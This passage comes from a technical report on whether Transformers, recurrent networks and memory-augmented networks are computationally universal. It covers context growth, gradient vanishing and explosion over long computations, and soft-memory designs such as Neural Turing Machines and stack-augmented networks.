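where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A million tokens fill about 131 GB, more than the memory of most single graphics processors. An ordinary processor executes a million simple instructions in about a millisecond, and the millionth costs no more than the first.

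The EPFL group listed this growth under "Exploding Computation Time", although the computation per token rises only in proportion to the length of the text.

### Throwing away finished work

Most of the log soon becomes useless, because only the latest write to each cell matters. If the million-step machine uses only 1,000 cells, at most 1,000 records matter at any moment.

In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) let the model mark work for deletion. The model learns to write three special tokens: one opens a sub-problem, one separates the working from its answer, and one closes the sub-problem. When the closing token appears, a fixed rule outside the network deletes the working and the markers and keeps only the answer. Sub-problems can be nested, like function calls in a program. The answer can also open a new sub-problem, so the model can replace long working with a shorter statement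 of what remains to be done.

For a Turing machine, that shorter statement can be the current contents of the tape. Copying out s cells after every s steps adds about one token per step, and the text never gets much longer than the tape. Yang and colleagues prove that a fixed-size Transformer with this rule can simulate t steps in s cells with a number of tokens proportional to t and a window proportional to s. Ignoring constant factors, for the million-step machine with 1,000 cells, the comparisons per head fall from 5 × 10¹¹ to about 10⁹, and the cache shrinks from 131 GB to 131 MB. Deletion adds a little computation, because the text before each kept answer changes and the model must recompute that answer's keys and values.

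Yang and colleagues tested the method on problems that involve a long search. One was SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Another was QBF, a harder version in which the formula must hold for both values of some variables. With ten variables, deletion cut the longest text from 13,804 tokens to 2,507 for SAT and from 151,661 to 649 for QBF. On ten-variable SAT questions, a model trained with an ordinary chain of thought got 50% right, no better than guessing, while one trained with deletion got all of them right. On a logic puzzle with five houses and five attributes of each, a model with 25 million weights and a window of 2,048 tokens succeeded 97% of the time. The training texts came from programs that already solved the problems and marked what to delete, so these tests don't show whether a model could learn by itself what is safe to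 delete.

The gain also depends on the computation. If a program keeps writing to new cells, little can be deleted, and the window grows almost as fast as the log would.

Li and Wang's queue saves the same amount of memory but, at up to 1,000 tokens per machine step, may need 10⁹ tokens for the million-step run. If a head compared each token with the whole window, it would make 10¹² comparisons, about twice as many as the log requires. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduced this slowdown by using many queues of different lengths. They split the tape at the machine's head into two stacks, as in the recurrent construction, and keep the top of each stack in a short queue that cycles quickly. Deeper symbols sit in longer queues, which the machine rarely needs to access.

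For a machine with k tapes and a Transformer with K attention heads across all layers, each machine step then takes on the order of s^(6k/K) tokens. With two tapes and 24 heads, the exponent is 1/2, so the factor for s = 1,000 cells is about 32 instead of 1,000. With 6,000 heads, which the authors consider realistic for large models, the factor is at most 2 for any tape that could physically exist.

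Each head in this construction always attends to a position a fixed distance back, and the distances grow geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). The model can therefore skip all other keys, and the computation per token stays constant however long the window gets. Li and Wang see this as evidence that a Transformer doesn't need to compare every token with every other token to be universal. But their result is purely theoretical, and the distances depend on s, so one must know in advance how much memory the computation will use.

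### What a model with a fixed window can do

Deployed language models have a maximum window and fixed-width numbers. Cui and colleagues argue that a proof that enlarges either one describes a family of models, one for each input length, and so does not show that any single model is universal. They compare such proofs with an old result about circuits: if a Turing machine decides a language in T(n) steps, then for every n, a circuit with on the order of T(n)² gates decides it for inputs of length n, yet nobody calls those circuits universal. All the proofs in their survey that enlarge the Transformer need a growing window, and all but two also need growing precision. Earlier, in *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed one Transformer of constant size that can compute any computable function if the prompt contains the right program, and acknowledged that bounded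 windows limit results of this type.

Cui and colleagues propose studying the whole system instead: a fixed Transformer, a rule for choosing the next token, and a context manager, the procedure that selects which stored tokens enter the window. The context manager can store unlimited text outside the window, and the system's power depends on what the manager is allowed to do with that text.

One common type of manager has the model summarize the text when the window is full, replaces the old text with the summary and continues reading. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offer commands that do this. Cui and colleagues prove that such a system is no more powerful than a machine with constant memory, because everything it retains from the text must fit in the window. It can therefore recognise only regular languages, and can't check in general whether a string is a palindrome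 or whether a sum of two binary numbers is correct.

The theorem doesn't show when a real model would fail. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000, the window has 10^1,000,000 possible states, which is ample for most tasks. The theorem also doesn't cover assistants that save files or run code. As Cui and colleagues point out, a manager that can execute Python programs makes the system universal regardless of what the Transformer does.

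Another type of manager shows the model the first few tokens of a stored string, appends the model's next token to the end and deletes the first token. The model thus rewrites the string over repeated passes. The string acts as a queue, as in Li and Wang, but lies outside the window. Since each step adds one token and removes one, the string never gets longer than the input. Such systems are exactly as powerful as a Turing machine whose tape length is proportional to its input length, and a window of two tokens is enough to achieve this.

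If the model may add up to two tokens per step, the string can grow and the system becomes universal. Schuurmans and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved this for a window of two tokens. They used this result to argue that existing language models can be universal without changes to their weights or memory beyond the string.

Dale Schuurmans had earlier taken a more direct route by giving the model a memory it can read and write. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, to a dictionary that stores text under names. In each cycle, a short program fetches a prompt from the dictionary, inserts the symbol that is under the tape head and sends the completed prompt to the model. The model outputs a few assignments, such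 as which symbol to write, which way to move and which prompt to use next. The program carries these out and starts again.

Without training the model further, Schuurmans wrote prompts for simulating a universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols. One of the states does the same thing for either symbol, so the model can receive only 29 different prompts. If it answers each one correctly, and always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the system simulates the machine exactly until the memory runs out.

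This is a sound way to make a fixed model universal, but the model contributes very little. It evaluates 29 if-statements, which a small table could do as well, and the dictionary holds the entire unlimited tape. The program that connects the model to the dictionary also parses the model's output and increases or decreases the head's position. Schuurmans restricted the text processing to operations a finite automaton can perform, to make sure the universality did not come from that processing. Even so, Schuurmans and colleagues later described the result as weakened by its reliance on these outside parsers.

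### Is a longer context a longer tape?

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) maintain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that context length is not a parameter of a Transformer. In their view, a Transformer can process inputs of any length, as a finite automaton can, and the limit in real products is a separate, practical matter.

The comparison with circuits seems too harsh on the better constructions. A designer can build the right answers for each input length into a separate circuit, so a family of circuits can decide problems that no Turing machine can. Merrill and Sabharwal's Transformer uses the same weights for every length, which rules this out. Only its window and numerical precision change, much as a computer with more memory needs longer addresses but still runs the same programs. In Li and Wang's first network, the weights and the precision stay fixed. The distance at which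 its head looks back must change, and an explicit formula gives the new value.

These networks come close to passing the first section's test, which is whether memory can be added without changing anything else. In that sense, an extendable context is a legitimate tape. Cui and colleagues are right about a product with a fixed maximum window and no outside storage, because it is a finite automaton. A company could enlarge the window without changing the weights, but experiments would have to show whether a trained model would use the new positions correctly.

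The two sides also differ less than they seem to, since every universal system that Cui and colleagues describe has unlimited storage too, controlled by the context manager. The location of the storage matters most for the amount of computation. When the storage is outside a fixed window, the millionth call to the model takes as much work as the first. When the window itself has to grow, as in the log, the millionth token requires a million comparisons per head unless the heads can find the relevant tokens without checking them all.

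## Why does the gradient fade or explode over a long computation?

A Transformer needs more memory and compute per step as its context grows. A recurrent network with a fixed-size state and fixed precision avoids this, but it is harder to train over a long computation because the gradient has to pass back through every step between an error and its cause.

### One factor for every step

Write one step of the network as hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, θ), where xₜ is the input at step t. The same weights θ act at every step, so changing them slightly alters the final state through each of the T steps. Backpropagation through time adds up these effects. If the loss L depends only on the last state, then

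dL/dθ = Σₖ ∂L/∂h_T · (J_T · J_(T−1) · … · J_(k+1)) · ∂⁺hₖ/∂θ

The last factor is the direct effect of the weights on step k, with the earlier state held fixed. The Jacobians in the brackets carry this effect forward to the end of the run. There are T − k of them, so the product has few factors for recent steps and very many for early ones.

In the simplest case, the state is one number and hₜ = w · hₜ₋₁. Every Jacobian then equals w, and the product over 100 steps is w¹⁰⁰. For w = 0.9 this is about 0.00003, so the early steps have almost no influence on the gradient. For w = 1.1 it is about 13,800, so the early steps influence the gradient far more than the recent ones.

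The Lyapunov exponent expresses this growth or decay as an average rate per step:

λ = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) · ln ‖J_T · … · J₁‖

Here ‖·‖ is the most a matrix can stretch a vector. Over a long run the product grows or shrinks roughly as e^(λT). In the one-number example, λ is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 or ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095. If λ is negative, two runs that start from nearby states converge, and if it is positive, they separate. The same product therefore governs how a disturbance travels forwards and how the gradient travels backwards. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) proved that this product also largely determines whether a nonlinear network's steps can be computed efficiently in parallel.

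For a simple recurrent network, each Jacobian is the recurrent weight matrix W multiplied by the slopes of the neurons' activation function. The slope is at most 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid, both S-shaped functions. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, used these limits to show that the gradient from distant steps must vanish if W's largest singular value, the most it can stretch a vector, is below 1 for tanh or 4 for the sigmoid. (The paper calls this the largest eigenvalue, but the proof needs the singular value, which can be bigger.) Above that threshold, the gradient can explode but doesn't have to, because neurons near their maximum or minimum output have slopes close to zero.

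### Keeping a bit, losing its gradient

In the one-number example, w = 1 would keep the gradient constant, but any noise that entered the state would also stay there. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) argues that gradient descent cannot produce a system that meets three requirements at once: storing information for any length of time, resisting noise and being trainable in reasonable time.

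Their test case was a single neuron that stores one bit:

aₜ = w · tanh(aₜ₋₁) + inputₜ

When w is greater than 1, the neuron has two stable resting values, one positive and one negative, and its sign is the stored bit. A larger w makes the bit safer. The neuron's equation gives these figures for two weights:

| w | Inputs that can never flip the bit | Jacobian at rest | Product over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
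| 1.25 | below 0.08 | 0.62 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | below 0.53 | 0.17 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The neuron resists noise because its state moves back towards the resting value after every disturbance. The derivative measures how much of a tiny disturbance remains, so the same correction shrinks the derivative towards zero.

Bengio and colleagues proved a version of this for any number of neurons. Where the network's map contracts, sufficiently small noise can't dislodge the state, but the derivative with respect to earlier states goes to zero. Where the map expands, small errors grow and may push the state into the wrong memory. The result also covers a network that jumps quickly between stable states like a finite automaton, which is probably how a fixed-precision network would run a program reliably.

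This makes it hard to train a network with one part that detects an event and another that remembers it. Until the memory works, the detector has almost no effect on the final error, so it receives almost no gradient. Once the memory works reliably, the gradient fades on its way back to the detector.

In the experiment, training could adjust the neuron's first three inputs and its weight w, while the remaining inputs were noise. The neuron had to end near 0.8 or −0.8, depending on the class. On sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or w started small. In another test, w started at 1.25 and training succeeded less often as the sequences got longer. The noise in that test had a typical size of 0.45, far above the 0.08 that such a neuron is sure to withstand, so some failures may have come from losing the stored bit as well as the gradient. Simulated annealing,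 a random search that needs no gradient, did well on this task and two others, but needed about ten times as much training as the other methods.

The theorem applies only to memories that work by contraction, so it doesn't show that recurrent networks can't learn long dependencies. *Revisiting the problem of learning long-term dependencies in recurrent neural networks* (Johnston et al., 2025) reports evidence from more than 40,000 trained networks against the common belief that vanishing or exploding gradients imply poor long-term learning. The trained networks didn't always store information in stable resting states, and the learning rate (the step size η) strongly affected whether they succeeded. A network can also keep information in a state that drifts slowly, with Jacobians near 1. But a long exact computation can't tolerate much drift, so the 1994 trade-off matters more for programs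 than for many prediction tasks.

### What happens to a tape stored in digits

Siegelmann and Sontag's tape encoding stores a stack as a number q in base 4. The gradient figures below were calculated for this report from their formulas and are not a published result.

A push has derivative 1/4 and a pop has derivative 4. If a run contains 20 more pops than pushes, a small change in q grows by a factor of 4²⁰, or about 10¹². If it contains 20 more pushes than pops, the change shrinks by the same factor.

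Each head movement pops one stack and pushes onto the other, so sensitivity grows in the first and shrinks in the second. The product of these factors depends only on the head's net movement, so it returns to 1 if the head moves 20 cells to the right and 20 back. For a machine that never leaves a fixed stretch of tape, the stack values therefore contribute a Lyapunov exponent of zero. But the exponent is a long-run average, so it does not show that the product swings by a factor of a trillion along the way.

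These factors matter only if some gradient enters the stack. The loss usually depends on the symbols that the network reads, and the read-out σ(4q − 2) is exactly 0 or 1 for every valid stack. A small change in q doesn't change the read-out, so the derivative is zero, except for a stack holding a single 1, where q = 3/4 is at a corner of σ and the derivative is undefined. The derivative is nonzero only when q is between 1/2 and 3/4, and no valid stack has a value in that range.

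A correctly working machine therefore gets almost no signal about its stored content, because even a gain of 10¹² has little effect when the gradient it multiplies is near zero. If the machine wrote a 0 five hundred steps ago where a 1 would have led to the right answer, the derivative through the stack doesn't show this. Scoring q against a target value wouldn't help much, because a wrong symbol with nineteen others above it changes q by only 2/4²⁰, which is less than two trillionths.

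The gap protects the reading of the top symbol from small errors, but it requires flat stretches on either side. This resembles the trade-off that Bengio and colleagues found, but the tape encoding gains less robustness from it because it never pulls q back to a valid code. Small errors deep in the stack therefore survive and grow with every pop.

### Chaotic computations

Bengio and colleagues left open what happens when a network behaves chaotically, meaning that its state stays within bounds but never settles into a cycle, and nearby states separate exponentially. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) proved in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* that if a recurrent network becomes chaotic, its gradient diverges as the run gets longer, for almost every starting state that leads to the chaotic motion. The theorem covers simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs.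 If the network instead settles at a stable point or in a stable cycle, its gradient stays bounded, but the influence of early states fades.

An exploding gradient is thus not always due to bad design. A network that correctly reproduces a chaotic system has to be chaotic itself, so its gradients must explode. Repeatedly popping an endless random tape would also be chaotic, with λ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. But a real stack runs out of symbols, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the tape encoding.

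Mikhaeil and colleagues then trained networks on several chaotic systems, including the Lorenz equations (a simple model of convection), a driven oscillator, and temperatures from a weather station in Jena, Germany. They used teacher forcing sparingly. Every τ steps, they replaced the network's state with one calculated from the real data, which also cut the product of Jacobians. The best interval was close to

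τ = ln 2 / λ

which is the time a small error takes to double. For the weather data, λ was about 0.017 per step, which gives an interval of about 41 steps. On the Lorenz equations, an LSTM reproduced the system's characteristic shape well when forced every 30 steps, but not when forced every 5 or every 200.

Ordinary backpropagation with limits on the gradient's size did much worse, even with an LSTM. Cutting the run into windows of the best length and restarting each one from zero or from the network's own last state also did much worse. Training therefore had to put the network back on the correct path as well as shorten the product. Mikhaeil and colleagues could calculate a suitable state from the observations. For a program with hidden memory, someone would need a record of what that memory should contain.

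Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, found the same problem outside recurrent networks. In one test, they trained a controller for a simulated walking robot by differentiating through the physics simulator. The loss looked smooth when averaged over random variations, but the variance of the individual gradients grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Averaging the gradients reduces this noise slowly, since making the estimate ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many samples.

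Training failed when gradients were passed through all 400 steps, despite an extensive search over settings. Starting the controller with weights a hundred times smaller kept the gradients under control, because the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobians were then close to 1. Metz and colleagues also point out that one can estimate the gradient by perturbing the weights at random and comparing the resulting losses, without differentiating the simulator. These estimates don't explode, but they get less efficient as the number of weights grows. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't differentiate through the simulator, easily beat all their gradient-based attempts on this robot.

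### Clipping and cutting

The simplest remedy for an exploding gradient is clipping. If the gradient g is longer than some threshold, the training algorithm shortens it to that length and keeps its direction:

g ← g · threshold / ‖g‖

Pascanu and colleagues explained why gradient clipping can work. In the one-number network, the final state is w^T · h₀. Its first derivative with respect to w is T · w^(T−1) · h₀, and its second derivative is T(T−1) · w^(T−2) · h₀. When w is above 1, both derivatives explode, so the loss has steep walls. An ordinary step taken at a wall can move the weights far from a good region, while a clipped step leaves them nearby.

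Clipping can't restore a signal that has vanished. Pascanu and colleagues tested this with a stream of symbols in which an A or a B appeared near the beginning and again near the middle. At the end, the network had to report which of the four possible orders had appeared. Beyond 20 steps, training failed with or without clipping. They then added a penalty that pushes each Jacobian to preserve the length of the error signal passing through it. With both clipping and this penalty, training succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps, and the trained network also handled sequences twice as long. But the penalty moves the state away from the stable points that protect a memory, which makes explosions more likely.

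Clipping also fails on some exploding gradients. Metz and colleagues found no combination of learning rate and clipping threshold that trained their robot. Clipping scales down the whole gradient, so if early steps contribute a trillion times more to it than recent steps, they still do after clipping.

Truncation instead stops the backward pass after a fixed number of steps. This limits the length of the product, but removes the gradient for any dependency that spans more steps than that. If a network writes a symbol at step 200 and uses it at step 1,000, cutting the backward pass every 100 steps makes the gradient between the two zero. The network could still learn the right rule if the training data contain cases where it uses the symbol sooner. For the walking robot, only a narrow range of truncation lengths worked. The robot learned to lunge forward a little and stay on its feet when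 the length was too short, and learned nothing useful when it was too long. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) reports a similar conflict for networks trained inside physics simulators. In chaotic systems, full gradients explode over long runs, while the error of gradients cut between steps grows with the square of the run's length.

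### Gates, shortcuts and storage

The gates of an LSTM address the vanishing gradient more directly. The direct derivative of its memory cell from one step to the next is f, the gate that multiplies the old value. If f is 1, the gradient passes unchanged, but small departures from 1 compound. Over 1,000 steps, a gate at 0.999 leaves 37% of the gradient, and a gate at 0.99 leaves 0.004%.

The gates also depend on the network's earlier outputs, so the gradient can still explode along other routes. Metz and colleagues write that designs such as the LSTM gain stability by giving up the ability to model chaotic relationships. That seems too strong, because an LSTM trained by Mikhaeil and colleagues learned to reproduce the chaotic Lorenz system.

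Another approach gives the gradient a shorter path. In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, El Hihi and Bengio built networks in which some neurons update less often than others, so a signal can cross a long interval in a few steps. They tested networks with up to six time scales on sequences of up to 100 steps, in which only the first three inputs contained information about the answer. Adding time scales reduced the errors. Attention shortens the path further by connecting the newest token directly to every earlier one. When a Transformer trains on a recorded text, the gradient can reach a distant token without passing through a Jacobian for each token in between. This shortcut relies on a growing context, which takes a lot of computation to search.

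Even a gradient that neither fades nor explodes takes memory to compute. The backward pass uses values from the forward run to calculate the Jacobians. A recurrent network can discard these values when it is not being trained, but training normally stores them all. If each step takes 10 kilobytes, a million steps take 10 gigabytes. Checkpointing reduces this by saving only some states and recomputing the rest. With one saved state per thousand steps, the same run needs about 20 megabytes but requires roughly one extra forward run. Metz and colleagues note that, in general, checkpointing reduces the memory needed for N steps from N times that of a forward pass to about √N times.

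### Long memories make the weights touchy

Suppose that the Jacobians neither explode nor shrink quickly. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, found that training can still get harder as memory gets longer, which they call the "curse of memory". They studied the network

hₜ₊₁ = λ · hₜ + xₜ₊₁

where λ is now a trainable weight between 0 and 1, not the Lyapunov exponent. A disturbance to the state always fades, but the same λ acts at every step, so a longer memory retains the effects of more of its uses. For random, unrelated inputs with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squared sensitivity of the state to λ is

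(1 + λ²) / (1 − λ²)³

Taking square roots gives the typical sizes below. The memory length is the number of steps after which an input has faded to roughly a third.

| λ | Memory length | Typical size of the state | Typical sensitivity to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 2.3 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 7.1 | 501 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 22 | 15,800 |

Making the memory ten times longer makes the state about three times larger but about thirty times more sensitive to its weight. A step size that works for a short memory can therefore be too large for a long one. The sensitivity grows even faster if successive inputs are similar.

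Zucchet and Orvieto describe two remedies for this. The network can scale its inputs by √(1 − λ²), which keeps the state's typical size constant. Training can also adjust a different number, ν, and compute λ as exp(−exp(ν)). When λ is near 1, equal changes in ν multiply the memory length by equal factors, so training takes smaller steps in λ where small changes in λ have larger effects. For the unrelated inputs in the table, the two remedies together keep the typical sensitivity near 0.7 for long memories. They work less well when successive inputs are related.

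In an experiment, networks with 64 hidden neurons were trained to imitate smaller linear networks with long memories. A design with both remedies, in which each number in the state evolves separately, did much better than an ordinary linear recurrent network, with about a tenth as many weights. Most of the advantage came from separating the state into small independent blocks. This concentrates the sensitivity in a few identifiable weights, so Adam, a popular version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, can take small steps for those weights and larger ones for the rest. In a fully connected network, the sensitivity spreads over all the weights, so Adam has to take small steps for all of them.

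The theory applies exactly only to linear networks of this separated kind. At the start of training on ordinary text, GRUs behaved much as it predicts, and their gradients stayed about the same size as their memory grew longer. The theory covers only how training proceeds, not how much a network can store or whether it will handle longer inputs. Separating the state makes training easier but also restricts what the network can compute.

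## What happens when memory is read and written softly so that gradients can pass?

A network with a separate memory doesn't need numbers with unlimited digits or an ever-longer text, but its controller has to choose which memory cell to use. An all-or-nothing choice gives training no useful derivative. The controller in *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) instead uses every cell at once, some much more than others.

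### Reading and writing every cell

The memory has N cells, each holding a short list of numbers M(i). At each step a read head gives every cell a weight w(i) between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The head returns the weighted average

r = Σᵢ w(i) · M(i)

A write head has weights of its own and changes every cell in proportion to them:

M(i) ← M(i) · (1 − w(i) · e) + w(i) · a

Here e, with entries between 0 and 1, controls how much to erase, and a is the new content. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, these formulas describe an ordinary read and write.

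The derivative of the result with respect to the weight w(i) is M(i), the content of cell i. Suppose the head puts weight 0.9 on a cell containing 0 and 0.1 on a cell containing 1, and the right answer is 1. The read gives 0.1, and training can use the gradient to shift weight toward the second cell. A hard head on the first cell would read 0 and provide no gradient toward the second.

The controller can set the weights by content. It produces a key k, and each cell gets a weight according to how similar its content is to the key:

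w(i) = exp(β · K(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β · K(k, M(j)))

K is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction, and β sets how strongly the head favours the best match. A Transformer's attention works in nearly the same way, except that a Transformer can only add to its context and this controller can also overwrite its memory.

Alternatively, the controller can move the previous weights along the memory, like a tape head. It gives each possible move m a weight s(m), and the new weights are

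w̃(i) = Σⱼ w(j) · s(i − j)

### How a head loses its place

Suppose the controller should move the head one cell to the right and gives that move a weight of 0.98. After 100 such steps, the share of the weight that has made every move correctly is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Where the rest ends up depends on how the remaining 0.02 is divided at each step. The table compares putting all of it on staying put with putting 0.01 on staying put and 0.01 on moving two cells.

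| After 100 moves | Two cells behind | One behind | Right cell | One ahead | Two ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors always fall short | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors split evenly | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

When the errors split evenly, some cancel, so more weight ends up on the correct cell, but that cell still supplies less than a third of what the head reads.

Stray weight also damages stored data. If each write is set to erase its target fully, a cell that isn't the target but receives a weight of 0.001 loses 0.1% of its remaining content. After 1,000 such writes, it keeps 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original content.

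Graves and colleagues therefore added a sharpening step. It raises each weight to a power γ of at least 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1:

w(i) = w̃(i)^γ / Σⱼ w̃(j)^γ

With sharpening at γ = 2 after every move, the head with evenly split errors would keep about 0.9998 of its weight on the right cell indefinitely. Sharpening has to happen early, because if it were first applied after the 100 moves in the table's first row, it would increase the weight on the wrong cells.

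Sharpening also weakens the gradient. In a content lookup, the derivative of a cell's weight with respect to its similarity score is β · w(1 − w). For the same β, this is about a hundred times smaller at w = 0.9998 than at w = 0.98. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong cell therefore gets little gradient to correct the error, like the neuron in the previous section that stored its bit too safely.

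### What the first machines learned

Graves and colleagues trained a Neural Turing Machine with 128 cells to copy sequences of one to 20 random eight-bit vectors. From examples alone, it learned to write the vectors to successive cells, return to the first one and read them back in order. It copied sequences of 50 vectors with very few mistakes, while an LSTM failed soon after 20. On a sequence of 120, it repeated one vector, which put everything after it one place late. On sequences longer than 128, the head wrapped around and overwrote the beginning.

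Another task was to copy a sequence a given number of times and then write an end marker. After training on up to ten repetitions, the machine had learned the program's inner loop and could keep copying the sequence beyond ten. But it had no reliable counter for the outer loop, so it wrote the end marker after every repetition from the twelfth on.

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) presented the Differentiable Neural Computer, a successor to the Neural Turing Machine. A usage value for each memory cell lets the controller find free cells and release old ones. For a memory of N cells, an N × N table L records the order of writing. L(i, j) is close to 1 if the controller wrote to cell i right after cell j. Multiplying the read weights by L moves the read head to the cell written next, wherever it is in memory.

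The team trained this machine on random graphs of gradually increasing size and then gave it a map of part of the London Underground. It followed seven-step routes with 98.8% accuracy but found four-step shortest paths with only 55.3%. The best LSTM they found reached 37% on the easiest level of the route-following task, after almost twice as many training examples.

Following a long chain of links means multiplying by L repeatedly, so the blur returns. In *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control*, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) found that the weights in a trained network spread further with each link. The network had largely stopped using the links and looked cells up by content instead.

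The machine has another fault in how it frees memory. Releasing a cell lowers its usage value but leaves its content in place, so a later search can match both the old data and the new. This matters when a network has to store and repeat many sequences in turn and mark the start of each one. The original design failed at this task, but a version that wiped released cells and sharpened the links solved it without error. Sharpening made results worse on a task in which the network had to recall the item that follows a given one.

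### The cost of touching every cell

A soft read requires computation proportional to N at every step, even if almost all the weights are near zero. If training stores the whole memory at every step for the backward pass, it also needs space proportional to N × T for a run of T steps.

*Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (Rae, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) measured the time and storage this takes and introduced Sparse Access Memory, a design that needs less of both. Each read uses only a few cells, typically four or eight, which an index finds without scanning the whole memory. Each write changes only a few cells, and the program logs the changes. It undoes them one at a time during the backward pass, so it never needs a second full copy of the memory.

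| | Neural Turing Machine | Sparse Access Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a forward and backward pass, a million cells | 12 s | 7 ms |
| Extra storage to train over 100 steps, 64,000 cells | 29 GiB | 7.8 MiB |

The sparse networks learned copying, recall and sorting about as fast as the dense ones or faster, even though the gradient reaches only the few cells that the head reads. One network trained on recall sequences of up to 10,000 items could handle sequences of 200,000. Averaging over all N cells therefore seems unnecessary for training, at least when similarity to a key is a good guide to the right cell.

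The link table of the Differentiable Neural Computer is larger than the memory itself and would have 10¹² entries for a million cells. Graves and colleagues showed that keeping about eight links per cell works as well in practice and reduces the work per step to the order of N log N for N cells.

### A fixed memory is a finite one

All these machines are finite automata when N is fixed and each number is stored in a fixed number of bits. Chung and Siegelmann point out that the Neural Turing Machine and its successor can simulate only Turing machines with a bounded tape.

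This limit is less serious than it is for an ordinary recurrent network, because the number of weights doesn't depend on N, the number of memory cells. Graves and colleagues trained a Differentiable Neural Computer with one memory size and then gave it a larger memory without retraining. They suggested adding cells automatically whenever the memory fills up, which would in principle make it unbounded.

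Soft lookup becomes less sharp as the memory grows. Suppose one cell matches the key perfectly, with similarity 1, and all the others have similarity 0. With β = 10, the right cell gets a weight of 0.994 among 128 cells, but only 0.02 among a million. To keep the lookup equally sharp, β has to grow with the logarithm of the number of cells, N. The formula allows any β, but training on a small memory doesn't push the controller to produce such large values. Sparse Access Memory avoids most of this dilution by retrieving only the few best matches.

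### Stacks that grow

In 2015, two groups built soft versions of the stack, a simpler memory that can grow without making lookup harder. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, let the controller split each action into a share of pushing and a share of popping, which add up to 1. Every cell below the top then becomes a mixture of its two neighbours:

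sₜ[i] = push · sₜ₋₁[i − 1] + pop · sₜ₋₁[i + 1]

The top cell mixes the new value with the one below it in the same way. If the controller gives the correct action 98% of the weight each time, only about 45% of a stored value has followed the correct path after 40 actions.

Joulin and Mikolov trained their network with soft pushes and pops, then rounded the controller's decisions to definite ones during testing. One task was to continue strings of n a's, m b's and then n + m c's, with n + m below 20 in training and lengths of up to 60 in the test. The soft network was right on 43.3% of the lengths, and rounding raised this to 100%. The soft network had evidently learned the correct procedure but carried it out too imprecisely. On harder tasks gradient descent often failed, and the researchers restarted it from new random weights until a run succeeded.

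Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, avoided mixing the stored values. Their stack keeps each value unchanged and gives it a strength. A pop of size u removes a total strength of u, starting from the top. A read takes a total strength of 1, also from the top:

rₜ = Σᵢ min( sₜ[i], max(0, 1 − Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ sₜ[j]) ) · vᵢ

For example, if v₁ is pushed with strength 0.8 and then v₂ with strength 0.5, the read returns 0.5 · v₂ + 0.5 · v₁. A pop of 0.9 then removes all of v₂ and leaves v₁ with strength 0.4. The read combines the two vectors, but the stored vector v₁ is unchanged, so a later read can recover more of it than a mixed stack could.

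The group trained LSTMs with these memories on sequences of 8 to 64 symbols and tested them on sequences of 65 to 128. The scores are the share of test sequences that the models got entirely right.

| Network | Copying | Reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Best plain LSTM | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| With a stack | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| With a queue | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| With a double-ended queue | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A stack returns symbols in reverse order and a queue returns them in the original order, so most of the success came from choosing the right memory for the task. The double-ended queue is better evidence of learning because it supports both orders, so the controller has to learn which one the task requires.

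Early results varied greatly with the random starting weights, and Grefenstette and colleagues traced this to the gradient. If an untrained controller pops more strongly than it pushes, each value disappears one step after it arrives. No later read depends on that value, so no gradient reaches the push through the stack, and the gradient for the pop is zero. Starting with a bias against popping fixed this for every random seed they tried on short copying tasks. So a network with soft memory can still fail to learn, because the gradient only reaches memories that the network already keeps.

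Chung and Siegelmann chose the opposite trade-off. Their universal network has 54 neurons of fixed precision and two stacks with definite pushes and pops. The neuron count comes from the same kind of formula as for their 40-neuron network, plus 14 neurons to manage the stacks. Each tape neuron holds up to p symbols. When it is full, the network pushes a block of p symbols onto the stack, and when it is empty, the network pops one back. The kth block from the top can't change for at least kp machine steps, so the work per step doesn't depend on how much is stored.

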